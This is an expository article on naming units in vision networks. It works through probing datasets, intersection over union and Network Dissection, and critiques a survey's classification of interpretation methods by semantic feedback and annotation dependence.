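# Semantic Feedback in Visual Model Interpretation and Its Dependence on Annotated Data

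## Background: units, activation maps and probing datasets

A neural network that recognises images learns its internal features from examples rather than having them specified by its designers. Model interpretation is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to find out, after training, what those features are. Some methods produce pictures, such as patches cut from photographs, heatmaps, or synthetic images that strongly excite one part of the network, and a person must then decide what the pictures have in common. Other methods produce words, such as "lamp" or "water but not blue". The words usually come from images that people have labelled by hand, sometimes pixel by pixel, which is slow. This raises the practical question of how much labelling a description in words needs, and whether a richer description needs more.

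### From an image to activation maps

Most of this research deals with convolutional neural networks (CNNs), for years the standard design in computer vision. A CNN takes in a colour photograph as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. A convolutional layer holds a set of filters, or kernels, which are small blocks of weights. As Dumoulin and Visin (2016) explain in *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*, each filter slides across the input, and at every position the network multiplies each weight by the number underneath it, adds up the products and writes the sum into the matching cell of a new grid. If the input consists of several grids, as with the three colours, the filter has one slice of weights for each and the layer adds the results, so one filter always gives one output grid. The network then usually applies a simple function to each number in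 that grid, often one that turns negative numbers into zero.

The output grid is called an activation map, or feature map. It has one value per location, and a high value means the input around that location closely matches the filter's weights. The filter uses the same weights at every location, so one that detects vertical edges detects them anywhere in the image.

Activation maps tend to shrink from layer to layer. For an input $i$ cells wide, a filter $k$ cells wide, a border of $p$ zeros on each side and a step of $s$ cells, the width of the map is

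$$o = \left\lfloor \frac{i + 2p - k}{s} \right\rfloor + 1.$$

A 3×3 filter that moves one cell at a time over a 5×5 input with no added border gives a 3×3 map. Pooling layers shrink the maps further by replacing each small window with its average or maximum. Four rounds of pooling that each halve the height and width reduce a 224×224 grid to 14×14. Deep maps are therefore coarse and have to be stretched to cover the original photograph.

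A layer is one stage of this processing. Each convolutional layer takes in all the maps from the layer before it and produces one map per filter. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) studies the network VGG-16 most closely. VGG-16 has thirteen convolutional layers, and the last has 512 filters, so it produces 512 maps for every image. Three fully connected layers, which have no grid, then turn these maps into a prediction.

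A unit is one channel of a layer, made up of a filter and the map it produces. Many papers use the term "neuron" instead. The VGG-16 network in the 2020 study was trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene, including "airfield" and "hangar", but its training data had no airplane labels. Even so, unit 150 responded much more strongly to airplanes than to other things. On photographs from ImageNet, a separate collection, this unit's peak value alone distinguished airplanes from other objects with 85.6% balanced accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

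Some authors use the word "unit" more broadly. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, count any function that assigns a single number to an input, including weighted combinations of channels. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) explains that recent work also studies learned combinations because single neurons are often polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated concepts. A CNN channel produces a map rather than a single number, but Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, note that existing methods often reduce the map to its average or maximum to simplify comparisons. This removes information about where the response occurred.

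### Interpretation and explanation

In *FICNN*, a survey of interpretation methods for CNNs, Behzadi-Khormouji and Oramas (2023) distinguish model interpretation from model explanation. They define interpretation as the task of determining which features of the training data a model has encoded, using the trained model, its internal representations and that data. They define explanation as the task of justifying a model's prediction for one input image by indicating which characteristics of the image the model took into account.

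When a scene classifier labels a photograph "ski resort", a heatmap that highlights the slope in that photograph is an explanation. Bau and colleagues (2020) offer an interpretation, finding that the four units whose removal most damaged the network's recognition of ski resorts respond to snow, mountains, houses and trees. They describe the contrast as one between "where" a network looks and "what" it is looking for. *Visual Explanation by Interpretation* (Oramas, Wang and Tuytelaars, 2017) presents a method that does both. It identifies the internal features that matter for each class, then uses them to illustrate individual predictions.

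Many authors use "interpretability" and "explainability" interchangeably, and those who distinguish them disagree about how. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, finds three positions in the literature: that a model must be interpretable before it can be explainable, that it must be explainable before it can be interpretable, and that the two words mean the same thing. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017), an earlier tutorial, defines explanation much as the survey does but sets aside the model's inner workings entirely, which would exclude most research on units. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, nearly reverses the survey's usage. It defines explainability in terms of the mechanism, or "how" a system reached a decision, and interpretability in terms of "why" the system did so and what the output means to the user.

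This confusion matters in practice because much of the work on naming units has "explanation" in its title. Oikarinen and colleagues, for example, use "neuron explanation" for a short text that describes what a unit responds to. By the survey's definitions, such a text is an interpretation because it makes a claim about the unit's general behaviour, which one photograph cannot settle.

### Probing datasets

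To find out whether a unit responds to lamps, a researcher runs a collection of images through the trained network, records the unit's activation map for each one and compares the maps with what the images show. The collection is the probing dataset. The network's weights stay fixed throughout. Yan and colleagues write the general procedure as

$$\hat{c} = \arg\max_{c \in C} \; \widehat{\mathrm{sim}}(f, c; D_{\text{probe}}).$$

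Here $f$ is the unit, $C$ is the concept vocabulary (the list of permitted names), $D_{\text{probe}}$ is the probing dataset, and $\widehat{\mathrm{sim}}$ is a score for how well the unit's activity matches the presence of concept $c$ in those images. The method gives the unit the name with the highest score. Only $f$ comes from the network, and the person doing the probing chooses the vocabulary, images, labels and score.

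The training images can serve as a probing dataset, and Oikarinen and colleagues list them among the typical choices, but they seldom carry the necessary labels. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) examined networks trained on ImageNet, with 1.2 million images in 1,000 classes, or Places365, with 1.6 million images in 365 scene categories. A photograph in Places365 is labeled "kitchen" or "coast", but the lamps or boats in it are not labeled. The researchers therefore assembled a separate probing dataset, Broden, from existing collections in which people had marked objects, parts, materials and textures. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) observe that the probing dataset is typically not the training dataset, and that researchers have chosen it almost entirely based on which concept labels are available.

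This fits poorly with the survey's definition of interpretation as finding out what the model learned from its *training* data. A unit may have learned something that the probing images rarely show, or that nobody labelled in them. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that the names change with the probing dataset, so they recommend using probing images whose distribution resembles that of the training set. Another option is to keep the images close to the training data and get the labels elsewhere. In the 2020 study, Bau and colleagues probed the scene classifier with held-out images and used a second network, trained to outline objects, to mark the concepts in them.

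### One image, three kinds of label

Labels differ in how much they record. The grid below represents a photograph, eight pixels wide and six high, of a lamp (L) on a table (T) in front of a wall (W), with the floor (F) underneath.

```
W W W W W W W W
W W W L L W W W
W W W L L W W W
W T T T T T T W
F T F F F F T F
F T F F F F T F
```

An annotator could label it in any of these ways:

| Form of label | What the annotator records | Amount of information |
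|---|---|---|
| Class label | "living room" | one name for the image |
| Image-level attributes | lamp: yes; table: yes; floor: yes; bed: no; water: no | one yes or no per concept |
| Pixel-level masks | lamp: the 4 pixels marked L; table: the 10 marked T; floor: the 12 marked F; bed and water: none | one yes or no per concept for each of 48 pixels |

For these five concepts, the attribute list holds 5 answers and the masks hold 240. A program can derive the attributes from the masks, because a concept is present if its mask contains at least one pixel, but it cannot derive the masks from the attributes. The class label is little help in deriving either, since many living rooms have no lamp in view.

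Real datasets combine several forms of annotation. The Caltech-UCSD Birds dataset has 11,788 photographs of birds in 200 classes, with 312 yes-or-no attributes for each photograph. Most of these describe the colour, pattern or shape of a body part; belly colour has 15 options, according to the technical report *CUB 200 2011*. The dataset also marks 15 body parts with points, which show where a part is but not its outline. ADE20K, one of the sources of Broden, has full masks. In *Semantic Understanding of Scenes through the ADE20K Dataset*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2016) selected about 25,000 images to cover 900 scene categories. A single expert outlined and named the objects in them, on average 19.5 per image, along with the parts of many objects. The same expert also added attributes to individual objects, such as whether something hides part of a chair, rather than to the image as a whole.

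The letter grid is a simplification because it allows each pixel only one label. Masks can overlap, so Broden labels a dark pixel on a cat's leg as "cat", "leg" and "black". Broden does not outline scenes and textures, so their labels apply to the full image.

### Intersection over union

With a mask for "lamp" in hand, there are two regions to compare: the pixels where the unit fires and the pixels that the annotator marked. Activation values are graded, so "fires" presupposes a cut-off, which each method has to set. Intersection over union (IoU), also known as the Jaccard index, divides the area that the two regions share by the area that either covers:

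$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

It is 0 when the regions do not touch and 1 when they coincide.

Suppose a photograph measures 200 by 250 pixels, or 50,000 in all. The unit fires on 1,000 of them, the annotator has marked 4,000 as "lamp", and 600 are in both regions. Adding 1,000 to 4,000 counts the shared 600 twice, so the union is 4,400 pixels and the IoU is 600/4,400, or about 0.136.

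The score of 0.136 is low in one respect, since the unit covers only 15% of the lamp. But 60% of the unit's region lies on the lamp, and a region of 1,000 pixels could not have scored above 1,000/4,000, or 0.25. The score is respectable by the standards of the field. In *Network Dissection*, Bau and colleagues counted a unit as a detector for a concept once its IoU passed 0.04, and the airplane unit of the 2020 study scored 0.09. Those figures pool the pixels of many images, so the comparison with a single photograph is rough.

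Simpler scores than IoU can be misleading. One such score is the share of pixels on which the unit's activity matches the annotation. In the lamp photograph, the two differ on 3,800 pixels and match on the other 92.4%, but a unit that never fires would still match on 92.0%. IoU ignores the large area where there is neither lamp nor activity, so it gives a unit that never fires a score of zero.

Measuring the overlap from only one side is no better. Oikarinen and colleagues imagine a unit that fires on pets and a probing dataset of six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The unit fires on the dogs and the cat.

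| Candidate name | Share of the firing images that show it | Share of the images showing it on which the unit fires | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The first share is the same for "pet" and the overly general "animal", and the second is perfect for "dog", "cat" and "pet" alike. Only IoU is higher for "pet", the correct name, than for the other three.

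The pet example counts whole images, while the lamp example counts pixels. The formula is the same, but counting pixels requires masks, while an attribute list is enough for counting images. The choice also affects how a unit is judged. With image-level labels, the lamp photograph counts as a complete success because the unit fired somewhere in an image that contains a lamp, and the result would be the same if the unit had fired only on the table under the lamp.

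## Semantic feedback and annotation dependence defined

Behzadi-Khormouji and Oramas compare 33 interpretation methods on six factors, including feedback semanticity and annotation dependence. They define feedback semanticity as whether people can connect a method's output with a concept meaningful to them, including whether the method can attach such a concept to the network's internal units. Output that meets this criterion is semantic feedback. Annotation dependence is the level of annotation a method needs to operate.

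The word "can" in the first definition is ambiguous. Anyone who looks at twenty patches of black and white stripes can connect them with "zebra", even if the method never supplied that word. On a lenient reading, almost any clear picture is semantic feedback, while on a strict reading the output must come with a name. Behzadi-Khormouji and Oramas mostly apply the strict reading. They do not count most methods that only produce pictures as semantic, arguing that nothing guarantees that the pictured patterns correspond to a concept.

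Annotation dependence is defined as a matter of degree, but their summary table lists each method as either "dependent" or "independent". A method counts as dependent if it needs labels beyond those used to train the network, so one that relies on a million class labels from training still counts as independent. This is reasonable for an ordinary classifier, whose labels already exist, but less so for the self-supervised networks that Laina, Asano and Vedaldi (2022) study in *Measuring the Interpretability of Unsupervised Representations via Quantized Reverse Probing*, which learn from images without labels.

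### Five kinds of picture

Another factor in the survey is how a method presents its findings. The table below lists the five visual forms, with counts from the rows of the survey's own table.

| Form | What the viewer sees | Methods that produce it | Of these, marked semantic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic images | an artificial image, made for example by adjusting random pixels until a class score peaks | 7 | 0 |
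| Image patches | pieces or highlighted regions of real photographs | 16 | 6 |
| Exemplar images | whole photographs that share some pattern | 5 | 2 |
| Averaged patches | one picture, often blurred, that is the mean of many patches | 2 | 1 |
| Heatmaps | a photograph with a colour overlay on the regions that matter | 5 | 0 |

Five methods produce two forms and appear twice. Three produce no picture at all.

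The visual form of feedback does not determine whether it is semantic. Network Dissection highlights regions of photographs and adds a word such as "lamp". Without the word, its output would be the same kind of picture that ten other patch-based methods provide. Synthetic images are even harder to put into words. Behzadi-Khormouji and Oramas warn that the noise and unclear patterns in these images encourage confirmation bias, so that viewers see what they expect. The caption of their table nevertheless presents the five visual forms as categories of semanticity, presumably by mistake, because the table has separate columns for visual form and semanticity.

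### ACE: coherent groups without names

*Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) introduced Automated Concept-based Explanation (ACE), a method that produces feedback a viewer must still name. ACE starts with a trained classifier and a set of photographs of one class, such as police vans. The researchers used 50 per class.

1. A program cuts each photograph into segments three times over, into 15, 50 and 80 pieces. Small pieces tend to show textures and large ones parts or whole objects.
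2. It resizes each segment to the classifier's input size, runs it through the network and records the activations in a late layer.
3. It sorts the segments into 25 clusters by the similarity of their activations, keeps the 40 segments nearest the centre of each cluster, and drops clusters that are too small or come from too few photographs.
4. It ranks the remaining clusters by how much they contribute to the classifier's recognition of the class.

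For police vans, the important clusters included one of tyres and one of police logos. Ghorbani and colleagues supplied these names, since ACE returns only groups of segments. They describe the concept names in one of their figures as their own "subjective interpretation".

Human participants also evaluated ACE's clusters. When about 30 participants had to find the odd one out among six images, they succeeded 99% of the time with ACE's clusters and 97% with concepts that people had labelled by hand. In another test, 30 participants were shown four segments from one cluster and four random segments from the same class, and asked which group was more meaningful. They chose the cluster 95.6% of the time, then described their choice in one word. On average, 56% used the most frequent word or a synonym, and the two most frequent words covered 77% of the answers. For one cluster, 19 people wrote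 "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head".

People agreed almost perfectly about which images belonged together but much less about what to call them, and the difference between names such as "person" and "face" matters to anyone who wants to know what the network relies on. Ghorbani and colleagues take these results as evidence that the clusters have consistent meanings, but they are stronger evidence that the clusters are coherent. The number of concepts can be unclear too. ACE returned wavy, calm and shiny ocean surfaces as three separate clusters, and the researchers could not tell whether the network represents them differently or whether the clusters should be merged into one "ocean" concept.

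The survey correctly marks ACE as not semantic, but it slightly overstates the case in describing ACE as completely independent of image labels. The 50 photographs of each class came from ImageNet's training set, which people had already sorted by class.

### The survey's table, recounted

Behzadi-Khormouji and Oramas claim that semanticity and annotation dependence follow "more or less, similar trends". They observe that most methods give no semantic feedback and need no additional annotation, while a small group uses additional annotation to give semantic feedback. They add that methods that make a network interpretable by design, through changes to its structure or training, all work without external annotation and therefore cannot give semantic feedback.

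A row-by-row count of their table gives the following result.

| | Marked semantic | Marked not semantic |
|---|---|---|
| **Marked dependent** | 4 | 1 |
| **Marked independent** | 4 | 24 |

The four methods marked as both semantic and dependent on annotated data are Network Dissection, Net2Vec, Compositional Explanations and an earlier method that finds the units behind annotated visual attributes. Reverse probing, which predicts groups of similar activations from concept labels, is the only one marked dependent but not semantic. The four marked semantic but not dependent are unit naming by crowd workers, the Selectivity Index, interpretable convolutional filters and an interpretable decision tree. The remaining 24 have neither property. They include ACE, every method based on synthetic images, and the prototype networks, which compare parts of an image with learned examples.

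The two properties agree for 28 of the 33 methods, or 85%. Most of that agreement comes from the 24 methods with neither property, which IoU excludes. Nine methods have at least one of the properties and four have both, so the IoU is 4/9, or 0.44. The two properties are still associated, since four of the five dependent methods are semantic, compared with four of the 28 independent ones. But half of the semantic methods are marked as independent, and if those marks are correct, a method can obtain names without extra labels.

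### Names that arrive after training

The naming of units by crowd workers is the clearest case in which the mark is doubtful. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, compared two networks of the same design, one trained to recognise the objects in ImageNet and one trained to recognise scenes. For each unit, they took the 60 images that activated it most strongly and cut each one down to the region responsible. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, then looked at the 60 cut-outs and did three things:

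- wrote down the common theme in their own words, such as "car", "blue" or "vertical lines";
- marked the images that did not fit the theme;
- assigned the theme to one of six groups, which ranged from simple elements and colours to whole scenes.

As a check on quality, workers could submit their answers only if they had also rejected three planted images that did not belong.

A unit's precision was the share of images that fitted its theme. Around 60% of the units in each layer had a precision above 75%. In the deepest layer that still had activation maps, 15 of the scene network's 256 units detected buildings, 9 detected people and 6 detected lamps, each favouring a different type of lamp. In the same layer, 115 units did not detect objects.

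This precision is one-sided, like the first share in the pet example, because the workers saw only images that activated the unit strongly. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) criticises human studies of this type for being one-sided and for ignoring a unit's weaker activations.

Behzadi-Khormouji and Oramas mark the procedure as independent of annotation, presumably because nobody had to annotate the images beforehand. Yet workers supplied all the names by labelling the units after the network was trained. Zhou and colleagues also needed conventional annotation to compare units with objects in scenes. They translated the workers' free descriptions by hand into the categories of the SUN database, which had 8,220 fully annotated images of the relevant scenes.

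In *Interpreting CNNs via Decision Trees*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2018) train filters so that each responds to one part of an object, then build a tree that summarises which filters contribute to which predictions. Neither step uses part labels. But the finished explanations refer to parts by name, stating for example that a head filter contributes 2.32% to a prediction, so somebody has to decide which filter is the head filter. Zhang and colleagues explain in a footnote that they label the filters with part names after training the network.

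The training technique comes from *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017), which describes how to push filters towards object parts without additional annotation. The survey's "independent" is accurate, but "semantic" is harder to defend because the technique makes a filter respond consistently to one part without naming that part. Behzadi-Khormouji and Oramas justify the "semantic" mark on the grounds that the technique's inventors used Network Dissection, which requires pixel-level masks, to evaluate what the filters meant. The mark also conflicts with their own statement that interpretable-by-design methods cannot give semantic feedback.

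### Names borrowed from the training classes

The Selectivity Index is arguably the best example of feedback that is both semantic and independent of annotations. In *Understanding Trained CNNs by Indexing Neuron Selectivity*, Rafegas, Vanrell and colleagues (2017) collect up to 100 image crops that most strongly activate a unit and average them, giving more weight to those with higher activations. This average, which they call the neuron feature, is the visual part of the feedback. It is sharp if the crops resemble each other and blurred if they do not.

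The names come from the classes to which the images belong. If $w_j$ is the activation for crop $j$ divided by the unit's maximum activation, the relative frequency of class $c$ is

$$f_c = \frac{\sum_{j \in c} w_j}{\sum_{j} w_j}.$$

The class selectivity index then measures how few classes account for the unit's activity:

$$\gamma = \frac{N - M}{N - 1}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of crops and $M$ is the smallest number of classes whose frequencies add up to a chosen threshold. Rafegas and colleagues set the threshold to 1, so $M$ counts every class among the crops. With 100 crops, a unit scores 1 if they all show ladybugs, 60/99 (about 0.61) if they come from 40 classes, and 0 if each comes from a different class. In the fifth convolutional layer of the network VGG-M, more than half of the units scored above 0.6, while the first layers had no class-selective units.

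The index needs no labels beyond those used to train the network, so it is independent by the survey's definition, but it is limited to what those labels cover. ImageNet's classes describe whole images, so the index alone cannot distinguish a unit that responds to a dog's face from one that responds to its fur. A unit that responds to grass would be given the names of animals that tend to stand on grass. A person also has to look at the averaged picture to identify "dog-face" units.

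Rafegas and colleagues also define a colour index that does not depend on image labels. It measures the angle between the main direction of colour variation in the averaged picture and the black-to-white axis. A greyish average scores low and a strongly coloured one scores high. They suggest that an existing colour-naming program could add words such as "red" or "green". People would have to decide once which colour values count as red, but would not have to mark red things in photographs. This works because colour, unlike the presence of a lamp or a dog, can be calculated from pixel values.

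### Labels that the table leaves out

The survey's table also has errors in the opposite direction, where it leaves out a method's use of labels or meaning. For example, it marks TCAV as independent and not semantic. TCAV, introduced in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017), tests how much a concept such as "striped" matters to a prediction. The user defines the concept with a set of example images. Some experiments used about 30 images from a search engine, and other examples came from existing labelled datasets, including Broden, the collection that makes Network Dissection "dependent".

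Concept Whitening gets the same two marks. The method aligns directions inside a network with known concepts during training, using "an auxiliary dataset in which concepts are labeled" (Chen, Bei and Rudin, 2020, *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*). Behzadi-Khormouji and Oramas mention the extra dataset in their prose and contrast it with methods that need only class labels, but their table does not reflect this. Their discussion also includes reverse probing among the methods that provide semantic feedback, while the table has "No" for it in the semantic feedback column.

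Suppose tags on units and sets of concept images count as annotation, and any output that ties a named concept to something inside the network counts as semantic. If the marks of the 26 methods not discussed here stay the same, nine methods are both semantic and dependent on annotation, and 23 are neither, including the interpretable filters when nobody dissects them. Only the Selectivity Index is semantic without depending on annotation, and no method depends on annotation without being semantic. The IoU of the two properties rises from 0.44 to 0.9.

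This supports the survey's claim better than the survey's own table does, but part of that support follows from the definitions. If naming a unit counts as annotation, no method in which people name the units can be independent of annotation. Counting TCAV as semantic feedback is also generous, because the user supplies the concept and the method only measures its influence. Classifying methods only as dependent or independent leaves out most of what a person planning such an analysis would want to know, such as whether they must outline objects in thousands of photographs or find 30 pictures of stripes.

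### What carries the label, who supplies it and when

A more useful classification records where people or programs attach the labels.

| What carries the label | Example | Who supplies it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | Network Dissection, Net2Vec, Compositional Explanations | annotators of a probing dataset | before probing |
| Images, with attributes | attribute probes | annotators of a probing dataset | before probing |
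| Images, with predicted attributes | reverse probing | classifiers that learned from people's labels | during probing |
| Images, with training classes | class selectivity index | annotators of the training set | before the network is trained |
| Sets of example images | TCAV | the user, or an existing dataset | usually after training |
| Sets of example images | Concept Whitening | the network's designer, or an existing dataset | before or during training |
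| Units | crowd-worker names, decision trees | crowd workers or researchers | after training, for each new network |
| Nothing | ACE and most other picture-only methods | each viewer, informally | whenever someone looks |

When the labels are made affects which names are possible. Labels made before probing fix the vocabulary, but they can be reused for any number of networks. Crowd workers who label units after seeing them can write whatever they like, but their work applies to only one network. At 60 images per unit, they would have to look at 30,720 cut-outs to cover the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16. Example sets are easy to collect and can define almost any concept, but the user has to think of it first. Ghorbani and colleagues developed ACE partly because they worried that people would fail to choose the right concepts to test.

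The question of who supplies the labels has become more complicated since the survey, which omits methods that use vision-language models. Oikarinen and colleagues divide the methods for naming vision units into three groups, based on labelled concept data, generative language models, and CLIP or similar models, which learn to match images with text. Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026), in *LINE*, give a more detailed list of what each method depends on:

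| Method | Main dependency |
|---|---|
| Network Dissection | segmentation masks |
| INVERT | images with multiple labels |
| MILAN | a labelled corpus, used to train a model that writes descriptions |
| CLIP-Dissect, FALCON | CLIP |
| Describe-and-Dissect | an image-description model, a language model and an image generator |
| LINE | a language model and an image generator |

Both classifications group methods largely by the tools they use, which can obscure the contribution of human labels. MILAN belongs to the generative group, but its model learned from descriptions that people had written for the purpose. CLIP-Dissect needs no labelled probing images, but the user still has to supply a list of candidate names, by default 20,000 common English words. LINE has a language model propose names and tests each one on generated pictures, so it can go beyond a fixed list. But Zaigrajew and colleagues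 start its search from ImageNet's 1,000 class names and choose the most promising by running 50 labelled photographs of each class, 50,000 in total, through the network.

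## Network Dissection: naming single units with pixel-level labels

Network Dissection depends on human labels more directly than any other method for naming units. Bau and colleagues treat each unit as a tool for outlining one concept in photographs. They score the unit by the intersection over union (IoU) between its outlines and the ones people have drawn for that concept. The method requires no training, but people must already have outlined examples of every object, part or material that might serve as a name.

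### The Broden dataset

Broden, short for "broadly and densely labeled dataset", merges five existing image collections. In a conference talk, Bau and colleagues put its size at 63,305 images and 1,197 concepts. The concepts fall into six categories:

| Category | Labels | Source | Average images per label | What a label covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | 468 | ADE20K | 38 | whole image |
| Object | 584 | ADE20K, Pascal-Context | 491 | outlined pixels |
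| Part | 234 | ADE20K, Pascal-Part | 854 | outlined pixels |
| Material | 32 | OpenSurfaces | 1,703 | outlined pixels |
| Texture | 47 | Describable Textures Dataset | 140 | whole image |
| Colour | 11 | a program | 59,250 | individual pixels |

The label counts add up to 1,376, which is 179 more than the total of 1,197. The code that Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) released with the paper suggests that this is because one label can belong to several categories. A door, for instance, could be an object in one photograph and part of a car in another. The table apparently includes such a label once for each category, while the total includes it only once. To calculate scores, the code assigns each label to a "primary" category, the one in which the label has the greatest coverage.

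The overlap must lie mostly between objects and parts. The code adds a suffix to the names of scenes and colours, so these two categories share no labels with the rest. The colour orange, for example, stays separate from the fruit. All 179 repeats must then fall among objects, parts, materials and textures. Materials and textures together have only 79 labels, so at least 100 names must refer to both an object and a part.

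The five collections did not use the same words, so merging them took some editing. The code treats "aeroplane", "plane" and "airplane" as one concept, and "spigot" and "faucet" as another. It also blocks 29 synonyms that are too general or confusing, such as "machine" for a car, "throne" for a toilet and "plug" for a fire hydrant. According to a comment in the code, one of the programmers went through the candidate pairs by hand and kept those that seemed unambiguous. "Left arm" and "right arm" both become "arm", so a unit that responded only to left arms could not get a more precise name. Finally, Broden drops any label with fewer than 10 images.

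Colour labels are the exception to this manual work. A program looks up each pixel's colour value in a table and assigns the most probable of eleven names, from black to yellow. Other researchers had built the table from the way people use colour names on Google Images. Because the labelling is automatic, each colour can appear in 59,250 images on average.

Scene and texture labels apply to whole images, so the method treats every pixel of a photograph labelled "bedroom" as bedroom, including the view through the window. A unit that fires only on beds therefore can't match the "bedroom" label perfectly, even if it fires in every bedroom photograph and in no other photographs.

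### From activation map to name

The procedure has seven steps.

1. Run every Broden image $\mathbf{x}$ through the network and record the activation map $A_k(\mathbf{x})$ of each unit $k$.
2. For each unit, find the threshold $T_k$ that only the top 0.5% of its activation values exceed, counting every location in every image: $P(a_k > T_k) = 0.005$.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of the annotation masks by bilinear interpolation, which fills the gaps with weighted averages of neighbouring values. Call the result $S_k(\mathbf{x})$.
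4. Convert the enlarged map to a yes-or-no mask $M_k(\mathbf{x})$, which marks the pixels where $S_k(\mathbf{x}) \geq T_k$.
5. Compare this mask with the annotation mask $L_c(\mathbf{x})$ of every concept $c$:

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_{\mathbf{x}} |M_k(\mathbf{x}) \cap L_c(\mathbf{x})|}{\sum_{\mathbf{x}} |M_k(\mathbf{x}) \cup L_c(\mathbf{x})|}.$$

6. Give the unit the name of the concept with the highest IoU, and count the unit as a detector if that IoU is above 0.04.
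7. Count how many different concepts the detectors in a layer cover. This is the layer's number of unique detectors.

Each unit has its own threshold, so units with generally small values are not at a disadvantage. AlexNet, a 2012 network with five convolutional layers called conv1 to conv5, has 256 units in conv5, which makes 306,432 pairs of unit and concept to compare for that layer alone. Once the masks exist, processing conv5 takes about 40 minutes, according to the estimate in Bau and colleagues' instructions. A faster version of the software, CSAILVision's *NetDissect Lite*, processes a small modern network in about 20 minutes, but it enlarges the maps differently and so gives slightly different results.

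Step 5 sums pixels over all images before dividing. In the lamp photograph from the background section, the unit and the annotator agree on 600 pixels out of a union of 4,400. Suppose a second photograph contains a lamp of 100 pixels and the unit fires on exactly those pixels. The average of the two scores would be 0.57, but the pooled IoU is 700/4,500, or 0.16, because the first photograph contributes 4,400 of the 4,500 pixels in the union. If the unit also fires on 500 pixels of a third photograph with no lamp, the pooled IoU falls to 700/5,000, or 0.14. The method therefore penalises false alarms, unlike a test that uses only a unit's strongest responses.

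The score for a concept uses only images that have at least one label from that concept's category. The Describable Textures images, for example, have labels for texture and colour but none for objects. If one of these images showed a lamp, a lamp unit's response to it would be counted as an error, so the method leaves these images out when it scores "lamp".

This rule also hides some real errors. If a unit fires on both cars and polka dots, its score for "car" would leave out its responses to the texture images, and its score for "polka-dotted" would leave out much of its response to street scenes. The unit could look like a clean detector of either. The rule also means that a unit's candidate names are compared using scores from different sets of images. Within the images used for a concept, the method treats every unlabelled pixel as proof that the concept is absent, so a lamp that the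 annotator missed lowers the score of a unit that detected it.

The 0.04 cut-off is a convention. Bau and colleagues report that other values change how many units count as detectors but leave the ranking of networks stable. Typical scores are not far above the cut-off. In the version of AlexNet shown in their talk, the car unit in conv5 scored 0.13 and the road unit 0.15.

Step 7 counts concepts because many units can share a name. In the same network, 81 of the 256 units in conv5 were object detectors, but they covered only 40 objects, and two units were named "mountain". Dissection reports from different stages of training also show that a count of units can mislead. The early report, MIT CSAIL's *166/384 units covering 20 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04*, lists at least 19 units for "grass". The late report, MIT CSAIL's *99/256 units covering 61 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04*, has a smaller share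 of detectors (39% compared with 43%) but covers three times as many concepts. The early report is for conv4 and the late one for conv5, so the difference is not entirely due to training.

### What the thresholds rule out

The two thresholds, 0.5% for activation and 0.04 for IoU, together exclude some names regardless of what a unit has learned. Suppose a unit fires on 0.5% of all pixels and a concept covers a larger share $p$. The overlap cannot be larger than the area where the unit fires, and the union cannot be smaller than the area of the concept. Therefore

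$$\mathrm{IoU} \leq \frac{0.005}{p}.$$

This limit reaches 0.04 only if $p$ is at most 0.125, so a concept that covers more than an eighth of the pixels cannot become a unit's name, even if the unit fires only on that concept.

Few objects are that large. The ADE20K data file *objectInfo150.txt* lists the share of pixels that each of 150 common object classes covers. The table below gives the highest possible IoU for the four largest classes at the standard activation threshold and at two others that Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) also tried in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, an extended version of the original paper.

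| Concept | Share of pixels | Limit if the unit fires on 0.25% | Limit at 0.5% | Limit at 4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wall | 15.8% | 0.016 | 0.032 | 0.25 |
| building | 10.7% | 0.023 | 0.047 | 0.37 |
| sky | 8.8% | 0.028 | 0.057 | 0.46 |
| floor | 6.2% | 0.040 | 0.081 | 0.64 |

At the standard threshold, only "wall" is unattainable, although a "building" unit would have to be nearly perfect to qualify. Colours have a similar problem. Each pixel is assigned one of eleven colour names, so the average colour covers 9% of the pixels and its limit is 0.055. No unit can qualify for a colour that covers more than an eighth of the pixels.

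These limits are approximate for two reasons. The method sets the threshold on the small activation maps, and enlarging the maps changes the share of pixels above the threshold. More importantly, the method scores each concept on only some of the images, and a unit may fire more often on those than in Broden as a whole. If half of the images had object labels and a unit fired only on that half, it would fire on 1% of their pixels, and the limit for "wall" would double to 0.063.

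Some of the 1,197 concepts are also too rare to be assigned to a unit. When a concept's share of the pixels, $p$, is less than 0.5%, the limit becomes $p/0.005$, which is below 0.04 if $p$ is under 0.02%. For example, an object that appears in only 10 images, Broden's minimum, and fills a tenth of each would cover 0.005% of the pixels in 20,000 images with object labels. A unit that fired at the usual rate could then score no more than 0.01.

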